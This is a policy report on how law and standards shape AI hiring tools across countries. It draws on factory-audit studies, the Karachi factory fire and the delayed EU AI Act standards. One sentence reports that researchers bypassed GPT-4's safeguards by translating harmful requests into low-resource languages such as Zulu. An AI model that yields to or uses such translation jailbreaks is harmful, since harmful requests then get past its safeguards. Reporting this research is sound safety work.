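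Kenyan law looks at least as strong on paper. The Employment Act of 2007 bans direct and indirect discrimination in recruitment and puts the burden of proof on the employer, but courts still expect some evidence first. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled against six medical researchers who had accused their institute of racial discrimination, because they had not presented enough evidence to shift that burden. The women rejected by the hiring tool would face the same difficulty, since the best evidence is in the vendor's files.

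Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 also has a rule on fully automated decisions. The employer must notify the applicant in writing, and she can ask it to reconsider. The data commissioner can investigate, order changes and impose a penalty, but the penalty would be negligible for a vendor that sells hiring software worldwide. The maximum is five million shillings (a little under $40,000) or 1% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower.

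### How the law changes the vendor's choices

Suppose the vendor could close most of the gap by retraining the tool for $200,000, and cared only about fines. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower if it is a small firm. For a larger vendor, a little more than a 1% chance of a €15 million fine would be enough to justify retraining. In Kenya, even the certainty of the maximum penalty would not justify it. In Texas, the state's AI act imposes no fine for an unintended gap.

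Colorado's fines would instead push the vendor's customers to explain their rejections. The state can seek up to $20,000 per violation, and its consumer protection law counts each affected consumer separately. An employer that rejected 1,090 applicants without the required explanations could therefore face up to $21.8 million in theory. It could avoid those fines by sending the explanations, even if it left the gap as it was. The incentive to close the gap comes from discrimination lawsuits. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and customers and reputation matter too, but the calculation shows how the same test report can justify a repair in one market and not in another.

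The law also affects whether the vendor produces a test report. A firm that tests its tool may create evidence that later helps prove a case against it, while a firm that doesn't test can say it knew of no problem. This is the best argument for a safe harbour, which can reduce the legal risk of looking for faults. Colorado's repealed defence was sensible in this respect because it required firms to find and correct violations, and they could use it only against the attorney general, not against people harmed by a biased tool. A defence like Ohio's also encourages firms to adopt good security, but partly at the expense of the people harmed, whose claims it can defeat.

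### Do firms build to the strictest rules?

If the vendor retrains the tool for the EU, supplying the better version to Kenya costs almost nothing. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". Companies follow EU rules everywhere when the European market is too valuable to leave and making one product is cheaper than making several. If this happened with AI, national differences in law would matter less than the five-way comparison suggests, because the strictest regulator's rules would protect everyone.

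Privacy law provides evidence on both sides. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to consumers worldwide. But Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from terms with its Irish company to terms with its American one, which put them outside the GDPR's reach.

The early evidence from AI is mixed as well. Most large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Since they offer largely the same models everywhere, safety work done for the code should benefit users elsewhere. But Meta refused to sign, and in 2024 it had withheld its new multimodal models from the EU, citing the regulatory environment. A company that finds a strict market's rules too burdensome can withhold its products from that market, at least for a while.

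Firms have not settled on one document either. White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* reports that in 2026 some organisations in the EU were arguing that they could not comply with the AI Act without the standards they had been promised, while American organisations relied on NIST's. A few years earlier, the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, described much the same split between the US, the EU and China.

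Lawmakers have not consistently moved towards the strictest model either. Colorado's 2024 act, with its duties for "high-risk" systems, was the American law closest to the EU's approach, and the state abandoned it. The rules that states do adopt can also differ. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions both take effect on 1 January 2027 but have very different thresholds for which companies and systems they cover.

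There is little direct evidence for hiring tools, because the AI Act's main duties for them have not taken effect. The argument is probably strongest for training data and bias tests, because the vendor does that work once for the whole product. It is weaker for settings each employer can choose, such as the cut-off score. It is weakest for explanations and human review, which cost money for every applicant and are easy to limit in software to the countries that require them.

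A job applicant in Nairobi may get a fairer tool because a European regulator required one. If the tool rejects her anyway, she can't use the AI Act to ask a Kenyan employer for an explanation. Her complaint goes to Kenya's data commissioner or courts, which will apply Kenyan law to whatever evidence she has found.

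## Do standards work as well where public institutions are weak?

A job applicant in Nairobi and one in Berlin may face the same certified hiring tool, but the regulator in Nairobi is much weaker. Nobody has measured whether AI standards protect people less well where regulators are weak. The closest evidence comes from the codes of conduct that big brands make their factory suppliers agree to, which work much like standards. These codes set similar rules on child labour, working hours and safety in dozens of countries, and auditors visit each factory to check whether it follows them.

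### Similar codes in 47 countries

*Codes in Context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2014) analysed 44,383 audits of 21,836 workplaces in 47 countries from 2004 to 2009, using records from a large auditing company that shared them on condition of anonymity. The study counted only violations of rules that apply everywhere, such as those on forced labour, minimum wages and safety. It excluded the right to organise because auditors apply it differently from country to country. The average audit found 6.4 violations.

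The researchers then estimated how that number varied with the institutions of the factory's country. They held constant the country's wealth, the industry, the year, the number of earlier audits, the auditors' training and who paid for the audit, since audits paid for by the factory found fewer violations. The table shows the change associated with a difference of one standard deviation, a common measure of how spread out a set of figures is.

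| One standard deviation more of | Change in violations per audit | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Press freedom | −1.71 | 27% |
| Legal protection of workers' collective rights | −0.41 | 6% |
| Labour treaties the country has ratified | −0.28 | 4% |
| International campaign groups and other NGOs per person | −0.21 | 3% |

Press freedom has the clearest association with fewer violations. In the model, a factory in the country with the freest press would have less than half as many violations as a similar factory in the country with the least free press. The treaty result is weaker, because chance alone would produce an association that strong about 7% of the time. The NGO result could easily be chance, and it is hard to separate from press freedom because countries with a free press tend to have many NGOs.

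*Reinforcing Regulatory Regimes* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2013), an earlier version of the study, used 31,915 audits from 43 countries. Press freedom and treaties mattered in that version too, but strict employment law had no effect of its own and only strengthened the effect of treaties. The finding on press freedom therefore deserves more confidence than the one on employment law.

Every factory in the study had a code, so the study can't show whether codes work better in some countries. Suppose a code cuts violations from 8 to 5 in a country with a free press, and from 11 to 8 in a country without one. It prevents three violations in each, but auditors never visit factories without a code, so they record only the 5 and the 8 that remain. Toffel and colleagues say that they did not test the effect of codes. This gap matters less to a worker than to a researcher, because the worker has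 to live with whatever violations remain. A buyer who assumed that the same code meant the same conditions in both countries would be wrong whether or not codes work better in one of them.

The study has other limits. Governments may ratify mainly the treaties their factories already satisfy, and the researchers had no data on how actively each government enforced its laws. Violations also varied about twelve times as much within countries as between them, so national institutions can explain only a small part of why one factory is worse than another. The figures count only the violations auditors found, so if workers are more afraid to speak up in countries where the press is restricted, the true gap may be wider than the recorded one.

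### Hewlett-Packard's suppliers

*Production goes global, compliance stays local*, by Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues, studies a single buyer and comes closer to showing what a code does over time. It uses 484 audit reports on 261 factories in 14 countries that supplied the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP). HP's own staff did most of the audits. To check the audits, the researchers visited 45 factories and found only a few discrepancies. They also compared HP's results with those of outside auditors at 29 factories and found no major differences on labour.

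Conditions improved between a factory's first and last audit, with compliance rising clearly on 12 of 20 items. The share of factories that met the rules on banned substances in products rose from 50% to 84%, and on discrimination from 50% to 75%. But compliance on wages stayed at 57%, and on working hours it rose only from 22% to 30%, which could be chance. Meeting the rules on wages and hours costs a factory money every day, which may be why compliance with them hardly changed, though Chinese auditors had also become stricter about unpaid training time. There were no unaudited factories to compare with, so some of the improvement might have happened without HP.

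The improvement was also uneven. On industrial hygiene, which covers hazards such as fumes and dust, compliance rose from 44% to 100% among Mexican suppliers but fell from 28% to 25% among Chinese suppliers. But the sample included only nine factories in Mexico, so the increase there probably means that the number complying rose from four to all nine.

To look for a wider pattern, Distelhorst and colleagues divided the 137 factories with at least two audits into three groups by location. High-income countries had effective regulators and mostly free civil societies. Developing countries such as Mexico, Brazil and Thailand had weaker regulators but fairly free civil societies. China's regulators were about as good as those in the developing group, but people there had much less freedom to organise.

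The gap between the groups barely changed when the researchers accounted for differences between the factories, so those differences probably do not explain it. These differences included how often HP had audited the factory, whether HP had trained its managers, and whether it made specialised parts, which might have reduced HP's influence. The researchers also accounted for whether the factory was among HP's 100 biggest suppliers, whether it published a report on social responsibility, and whether the audit fell in the busy season.

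| Percentage points | Labour | Health and safety | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in China | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Improvement in other developing countries | 16 | 25 | 22 |
| Other developing countries' lead over China, before controls | 30 | 29 | 16 |
| The same lead, after controls | 26 | 31 | 13 |
| High-income countries' lead over China, after controls | 40 | 29 | 12 |

None of the factory-level explanations, including more audits and the one training programme the study covered, predicted better compliance once the analysis accounted for the country group.

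This is good evidence that location matters, but weaker evidence about which feature of a location matters. The lowest group consists only of China, which differs from Mexico in many ways besides its civil society. The developing group was also somewhat richer. Nearly two thirds of the audits in the larger study also took place in China, so both studies may partly reflect how Chinese factories differed from others in the 2000s.

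HP's code also shows how the same text can require different things in different places. It required factories to respect workers' right to form unions "in accordance with local laws". Chinese law allows only the official union, so a factory there could comply with the code even though its workers had no right to form their own.

### Penalties, complaints and newspapers

The interviews and factory visits suggest why the same audit led to repairs in one country and not in another. The simplest reason is that Czech regulators were becoming stricter, so a supplier that ignored HP's auditors also risked penalties from the state. In China, HP asked suppliers to obey the legal limit of 36 hours of overtime a month, but factory managers told the researchers that local labour offices had promised not to enforce it until workers reached nearly three times that. Many low-paid workers also wanted the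 overtime.

Workers also need somewhere to complain. HP's auditors found that factories in Guadalajara, Mexico, made applicants take pregnancy tests and kept agency workers on repeated short contracts that limited their benefits. Under pressure from HP, the employers set up a complaints procedure with a local labour organisation, CEREAL. It handled more than 4,000 claims, mostly about unfair dismissal, and settled them in one to three months, compared with one to three years in the courts. By 2009 none of HP's Mexican suppliers was breaking the rules on agency workers. The procedure succeeded without an efficient state, but it depended on the state letting an independent organisation operate and on the courts being available when mediation failed.

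Distelhorst and colleagues describe a Chinese supplier, which they call Gamma, that responded to HP's criticism by opening a branch of the official union. A year later, 6% of the workforce had joined, and only three of the 16 workers HP interviewed knew the union existed. One of the company's personnel managers chaired the branch. The factory had stopped fining workers for mistakes but was now underpaying them for overtime.

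Journalists can add pressure on factories by reporting violations hidden from auditors. Toffel and colleagues think this explains their result on press freedom, though they can't confirm this with their data. Governments that tolerate critical newspapers may also tend to run better labour inspectorates, which could explain the result instead.

### Certificates without the practice

Researchers call the gap between holding a certificate and following the standard in daily work *decoupling*. Toffel and colleagues (2013) list conditions that make it likely. A firm may adopt the rules mainly to quiet its critics, or find that they conflict with its efforts to cut costs. The people the rules protect may have no influence at headquarters, and outsiders may be unable to see violations. But even an audit that a firm agreed to for show can create routines and records that change how managers work.

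ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is a useful comparison because ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, follows the same basic template. Research on ISO 14001 is mixed. In 2005 Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones complied better with clean-air law. In 2007 Olivier Boiral described nine certified organisations in Canada where the standard was largely ceremonial and people maintained the system more for auditors than for their own use. In 2011 Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that certified facilities that put the standard into practice carefully had better environmental performance than certified facilities that did not.

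Allen Blackman's 2012 study of Mexico is more relevant to weak institutions. He used data on more than 80,000 facilities to compare plants certified to ISO 14001 with similar uncertified ones. Plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to get certified, but he could not show that certification improved their compliance afterwards. Together with the American result, this suggests that ISO 14001 is more effective where enforcement is strong, although the two studies used different methods.

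In contrast, a later study by Prakash and Potoski (2014) compared countries and found that wider use of ISO 14001 was associated with lower air pollution where environmental law was lax, but not where it was strict. This may be because a certificate adds little to what strict law already requires. The study is the best evidence here against the view that standards need strong institutions, because it suggests that standards can partly substitute for missing law. But it compares countries by how strict their law is, and a country with lax pollution rules can still have honest courts and a free press.

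Decoupling also happens in countries with strong public institutions, as Boiral's Canadian cases show. But those institutions probably make it riskier for a firm, since an inspector or a reporter might find out.

### A factory in Karachi

Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, burned down on 11 September 2012. It held a certificate under SA8000, a private labour standard whose requirements include health and safety. The Italian company RINA had issued the certificate 22 days earlier, on 20 August, according to *Q & A* (2012), which Social Accountability International, the standard's owner, published after the fire.

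The fire killed about 260 people, according to a judgment by Pakistan's Supreme Court summarised in Dawn's *State bound to protect life, enforce law, carry out fair probe*. Earlier reports gave 259 and 262. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* says that the fire left many bodies unrecognisable and that most workers had no formal contract. The police estimated that 1,293 people were in the building, but only 268 of the factory's workers were registered for social security.

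A federal report found that the factory had no fire alarms and that two second-floor exits were permanently locked. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Bars covered the windows, according to a press report reproduced in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*.

RINA had not visited the factory. It hired a local company, RI&CA, to do the audits in June and July, although the body that accredits SA8000 certifiers had not accredited RI&CA. Survivors said they had been forced to lie to auditors or lose their jobs. Much of this account comes from Clean Clothes Campaign, which later joined a complaint against RINA. RINA maintained, in a statement published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, that the factory met the standard when it was audited and that conditions had changed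 by the time of the fire. A buyer also wrote, in the Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, that outside auditors had returned four times, most recently in December 2011, until they had no fire-safety findings left.

RINA may be right that someone changed the building after the audit, but in that case the certificate had become misleading within two months, and nobody with the power to close the factory had noticed. RINA itself blamed the Pakistani government for not following up with inspections, which implies that the certificate depended on a working government inspectorate. SA8000 did require a safe workplace, so its text was not at fault.

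*The New York Times* published pictures of clothing labels in the debris, and campaigners traced them to KiK, a German discount chain that had been buying from the factory. KiK then paid $1 million into a relief fund, from which each bereaved family received about $5,500. In 2016 it agreed to pay about $5.15 million more. In 2019 a German court dismissed a lawsuit against KiK by four of those affected because they had sued too late.

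The families' complaint against RINA went to an Italian government office that promotes the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to the OECD, the families' side signed the mediated settlement but RINA refused to. The office then recommended, but had no power to order, a "humanitarian gesture without any implication in terms of liability" (Italian National Contact Point, *Italy*, 2020).

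Pakistan's criminal courts have not settled who was to blame for the Baldia factory fire. The police first opened a case against the owners over safety. About two and a half years later, prosecutors claimed that members of a political party had started the fire because the owners refused to pay extortion money. A court sentenced two men to death in 2020 (DW, *Pakistan sentences 2 men to death over garment factory fire*). In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned both convictions for lack of reliable evidence, and stressed in its detailed judgment that the state has a duty to enforce safety rules. *Labour unions, victims demand fresh probe into Baldia factory fire* (Geo News, 2026) reports that unions and victims called for a new investigation and said that promised compensation had not arrived. In October the court rejected the provincial government's request to review the decision (Abbasi,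 2026, *SC dismisses Sindh govt’s review pleas in Baldia factory fire case*). Even if the fire was arson, more people would have escaped from a building with alarms and unlocked doors.

One disaster can't show that certified factories are more dangerous than others, or that Pakistan's institutions alone explain what happened. People remember Ali Enterprises because the fire was so severe, and they rarely write about certified factories that didn't burn.

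### How far does this carry over to AI?

A garment factory and its workers are in the same country, so one set of institutions affects both. But a developer in California may train an AI model, a vendor in Germany may build it into a hiring tool, and an employer in Nairobi may use the tool. The factory findings should therefore apply best to work done where the affected people live, such as the employer's use of the tool.

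Deployment is the clearest case. Where the regulator is weak, an employer that skips human review saves money and risks very little. It is much like the HP suppliers that fixed their paperwork and machine guards but not their wages. If the comparison holds, a standard is more likely to get employers to write a policy on human oversight than to get recruiters to overrule the tool.

How well complaints work probably depends on local institutions too. But the workers who went to CEREAL knew that they had lost their jobs, while applicants rarely learn that a tool is biased. Even a well-run complaints office might therefore never hear from them. Journalists also have trouble detecting bias. In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, showed that a tool for predicting reoffending made different kinds of mistakes about black and white defendants, but it could do so only because Florida's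 public records law let it obtain the scores of more than 7,000 people. In a country without such a law, a free press would probably do less to keep AI vendors honest.

Model training usually takes place in the United States or China, so institutions there matter much more at that stage than Kenya's do. One correction to the model can also reach every customer, whereas HP had to deal with suppliers at over 1,200 sites. Weak local institutions may therefore matter less for faults in the model itself than the factory studies suggest.

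The same model can perform differently in different places. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu, and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. Newer models may do better. A regulator with enough power could require tests in local languages.

Some of the work behind a model is much more like garment-making. Developers pay contractors whose workers, often in poorer countries, label text and images. In January 2023 *Time* reported that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Sama held a B Corp certificate, a private credential for socially responsible companies. The findings on factories should apply almost directly to this work.

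AI also reverses the direction of the trade. HP's code had some force in countries where the law had little, because HP could threaten to take its orders elsewhere. Toffel and colleagues found a similar effect among customers. Factories had about one fewer violation per audit for each standard-deviation increase in how much people in the buyer's country cared about environmental and consumer causes. This pressure runs from rich customers to poorer producers. It might improve a hiring tool that a vendor also sells in Europe, but a Kenyan company that uses the tool on Kenyan applicants has no foreign customer to please. A multinational's local branch might face similar pressure if its head office cares about its reputation.

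### The missing AI data

No study of AI appears to be comparable to either of the factory studies. The Global Index on Responsible AI, first published in 2024, covers 138 countries, but it scores what governments and other organisations do about AI, not how particular systems treat people.

The closest data on compliance come from New York City, which since July 2023 has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it lets employers decide whether their software is covered. New York has a free press and functioning courts, so even strong institutions may do little if nobody uses them to enforce a particular rule. The study covers only one city and can't show what would happen in a country with weaker institutions.

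A better test would track one hiring tool at employers in perhaps 20 countries. Researchers would record whether recruiters read rejected applications, whether applicants learned about the tool and what happened when they complained. The sample would need both employers that follow the standard and employers that don't, a comparison that neither factory study had. Vendors may already have some of the data, since a tool's logs can show how often recruiters opened applications that the tool had ranked near the bottom.

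## What happened when the EU built its AI law around standards?

In 2026 the EU postponed the main part of its AI law, partly because the AI standards were late. The EU has experienced regulators, strong courts and four decades of practice at building laws on standards, so if standards can support an AI law anywhere, they should be able to there.

### Three years and one standard

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked the two bodies for standards in ten areas and gave them until April 2025. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act, so the committee began work from a proposal, more than a year before the final text.

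In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. According to the European Commission, the main problems were the standards' structure and scope, the level of detail in their technical requirements, and how they fitted together.

The committee missed the April deadline. On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final Act, and set a new deadline of 31 August, less than ten weeks away. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) justified the extension by calling the subject "technically complex and novel", which suggests that ten weeks was too little time. The committee missed that deadline too. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed publication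 after a successful public enquiry, without the usual final vote.

A month later, the Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk systems start only once standards or other support were available, with a latest start date for each group of systems. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for hiring tools would have begun.

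| What was due | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the ten sets of standards | April 2025 | Overdue since 31 August 2025, except for quality management |
| Duties for sensitive uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that lawmakers attributed the postponement to the late standards and to delays in setting up the national authorities that are to enforce the Act. Faster drafting of the standards would have solved only the first problem.

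The first standard to gain legal effect was EN 18286, on quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission published the standard's reference through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. At the end of November, EN 18286 appeared to be the only standard that gave a presumption of conformity with any part of the AI Act. The request that covers the other nine areas expires on 28 February 2027.

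EN 18286 covers Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system with written procedures for matters such as design, testing and reporting serious incidents. If the vendor of the hiring tool that favours men follows the standard, then once the duties apply, authorities will presume that its quality management system meets Article 17. That presumption doesn't extend to whether its training data are good enough or the tool is accurate, because those requirements are in Articles 10 and 15. The committee probably finished this standard first because experts can agree more easily on how a firm should organise its testing than on how large a gap between men and women is too large.

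### Tools that are already on the market

The postponement also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the Act's duties for it begin is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Vendors of hiring tools now have 16 more months to put them on the market before that deadline. According to Legal 500, the test applies to each type and model, which seems to mean that a vendor who has sold one copy in time can keep selling the same version to new customers.

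If a vendor launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and does not change its design, a woman it rejects in 2029 could not use the Act to demand an explanation from the employer, because the exemption covers firms that use a system as well as those that provide it. She would still have her rights under equality and data protection law, and the Act's bans would still apply. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if nobody changes them, and the original Act gave them until August 2030.

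Lawmakers often exempt older products because it would be harsh to make a manufacturer redesign something it had sold lawfully. The exemption should also matter less for software than for lifts, since few customers will want an unchanged AI model for long. But it gives vendors a reason not to improve exempt tools, because a significant change can end the exemption. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which roughly means a change that the provider's first conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An exempt tool never had such an assessment, so it may be hard to tell which updates count. A vendor that retrains its tool to treat women more fairly could lose the exemption, which it would have kept by leaving the tool unchanged.

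### Why didn't the Commission write the rules itself?

If standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications", technical rules with much the same legal effect as a harmonised standard. EU medical law, for example, has a detailed common specification for HIV tests. The Commission can use this power if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline, depart from its terms or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, and if no suitable standard is referenced in the Official Journal or expected there within a reasonable period.

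A provider that follows a common specification is presumed to conform, while one that doesn't must show that its own solution is at least as good. This makes common specifications harder to ignore than harmonised standards. The Commission must repeal a common specification once a harmonised standard covers the same requirements.

CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline, so the Commission could probably have used the power for some of the ten areas. In February 2026 it wrote that it had no plans to do so, explaining that standardisation reflects the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps issue guidance to fill the gaps, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

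The Commission arguably had reason to wait, because writing the rules itself would have required much of the same expertise and might have produced worse rules. But it had enough in-house experts to review every draft, and it told the Ombudsman that it could judge the final standards without outside consultants. Writing rules is harder than reviewing them and politically riskier, since the Commission would have had to defend any limit on error or bias as its own decision.

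### The code for general-purpose models

The duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. No harmonised standard for these models existed, so the Act provided for a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it in under a year, with comments from developers, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

The code gives no presumption of conformity because the Act reserves that effect for harmonised standards and common specifications. Articles 53 and 55 allow developers to rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Following the code gives a developer useful evidence but doesn't shift the burden of proof, so the Commission may still find the evidence insufficient.

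The distinction makes sense because a harmonised standard goes through a public enquiry, normally a vote by national standards bodies, and then the Commission's review, while the code went through a quicker and less formal process. Signing the code still has advantages. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and the Act requires it to take those commitments into account when it sets fines.

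The code was meant to serve until a standard replaced it, but that standard may be slow to arrive. The Commission's request of June 2025 covers only high-risk systems, so it won't produce one.

### Who writes the standards?

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying in Brussels, published a count of JTC 21's members. It had identified 143 participants, according to its questions to the European Commission (2025). More than half worked for companies or consultancies, while 16% were academics and 9% came from civil society. Euronews (2025) reported that the participants included four people each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon. These four companies had at least 13 people on the committee, about as many as civil society.

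By contrast, the European Commission says a March 2025 survey of members by the committee's task group on inclusiveness showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be correct. A self-employed consultant might appear as an independent in the survey and as corporate in the campaign group's count, and the two counts also come from different months.

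Outsiders can't settle the question, because the survey results are on an internal platform that requires a login. The platform's membership list shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission holds no official figures. Corporate Europe Observatory counted only the people it could identify, so it could have missed less publicly visible members.

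A headcount of experts is also an imperfect measure of power, because national standards bodies cast the formal votes on a European standard. But experts write the drafts, mostly by consensus, so a company that can pay several people to attend every meeting has more chances to influence the text than a charity with one part-time representative.

The Commission thinks it reasonable for industry to have a large role, because writing standards requires technical expertise and companies are their main users. That argument is fair for logging or cybersecurity, but less convincing where a standard affects people's rights, because job applicants, for example, are affected by what it permits even though they never use it.

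Civil society takes part in the committee's work. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standardisation, and all four follow JTC 21. The trade union body, ETUC, leads the task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Children's rights and equality organisations also participate.

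The organisations have few resources, though. On average the EU gives the consumer group, ANEC, €1.37 million a year, the environmental group €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. Small Business Standards receives another €1.65 million through a different type of grant. The total of about €4.2 million a year is for standardisation in every field, from toys to AI. The Commission's own evaluation found that these organisations still struggled with long procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of people who understand standardisation. They can comment on drafts but have no vote on the final standard.

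People outside Europe have even less influence. The voting members of CEN and CENELEC come from European countries, so Kenya's standards body has no vote on EN 18286, although a vendor may use its European practices in Nairobi. Kenya could take part in ISO and IEC's work on AI, but Roberts and Ziosi found that cost and time keep many poorer countries from participating.

CEN and CENELEC reply that they have done more than usual to inform the public about their work on AI. They point to a public website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. But the newsletter is of limited use for following the drafting. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers who want details to their national standards body. By the time of a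 public enquiry, the committee has usually made most of its choices, and outsiders can't see which alternatives it rejected or why.

### Two rulings that made standards part of the law

The committee's secrecy matters more because two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to treat standards as only private advice.

James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, bought crushed stone from Irish Asphalt for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder sued, and part of the dispute concerned a harmonised standard for this type of stone. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU's Court of Justice could interpret a text written by a private body. In 2016 the Court of Justice answered that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference.

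The same judgment limited the protection a standard gives a seller. The Court held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was fit for its purpose under the contract, so the buyer kept a remedy under national law that didn't depend on the standard. This suggests that a presumption of conformity with the AI Act would not automatically defeat a claim under national contract law over a faulty AI system, though the case was about construction products and other courts might read the Act differently.

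The other case began when two charities, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused because the standards bodies hold copyright in the texts and sell them. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It held that there was an overriding public interest in letting people read the standards because they were part of EU law.

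The rulings also gave the Commission more responsibility. It must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail and check that a standard satisfies the law before publishing a reference to it. After the 2016 judgment, it tightened its checks, partly to avoid legal challenges. The extra checks make it harder for a poor standard to gain legal effect, but they take time.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

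Corporate Europe Observatory used both rulings in a complaint about JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' employers, require consultants to name their clients, publish minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025, according to her office's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025).

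In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, wrote that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones about how firms design and use high-risk systems. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho thought this was hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

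In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, and officials attended meetings and commented on drafts but did not write them. The Commission rejected most of the campaigners' demands, however. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission publishes a reference to it, so the Court's ruling on access did not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

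The Commission also opposed applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude companies that make AI systems, and the committee would lose people it needs. This is a good objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to disclosing them. A committee could keep its expert from Microsoft and still publish her employer's name. The current code of conduct for CEN and CENELEC instead restricts participants from revealing who else took part or whom they worked for.

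Anjinho replied in April 2026 in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She praised the Commission's cooperation but thought important issues remained. She wrote that the Court had ruled on finished and approved standards but had not decided whether the public interest might also require releasing minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

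*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported the outcome of the European Ombudsman's inquiry on 27 November 2026. The Ombudsman, Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve the transparency of the organisations that write the standards. Her findings are influential in Brussels, but she can't compel the Commission to follow them. The request came after the Commission had given EN 18286 legal effect, so any new openness would come too late for the drafting of that standard.

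### The October 2026 proposal

By then the Commission had proposed changing the system. On 6 October 2026 it published a draft regulation on standardisation that would set clearer deadlines, help small firms take part, increase transparency and make some standards free to read. It would also allow wider use of alternative technical specifications. Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) reports that the aim is to cut the average time for developing a standard from about six years to four. Parliament and the member states still have to consider the proposal.

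Meeting the four-year target would not have kept the AI Act on its original timetable. Standards requested in May 2023 would have been due in May 2027, nine months after the duties for hiring tools were first due to start. EN 18286 was available in a little over three years, which is faster than the target, although the average may count some stages differently. An even faster process would give trade unions and consumer groups less time to read the drafts, unless they get more money and staff.

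### Was the design flawed or only rushed?

A supporter of the EU's approach could say that it needed more time. The Commission asked for standards on a new technology in under two years, though the average standard takes about six. It made the request before lawmakers had agreed on the Act, and had to issue a new request afterwards. Committees that write standards for toys or machinery, by contrast, can draw on long experience of accidents. On this view, the postponement was embarrassing but sensible, because a bad standard that carries a presumption of conformity could do more harm than a late one.

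The evidence supports this explanation for much of the delay. The Commission used its review as intended, to find problems with the drafts before any of them had legal effect. Some of the problems, such as poor coordination between documents, are also likely when experts have to write many related standards at once.

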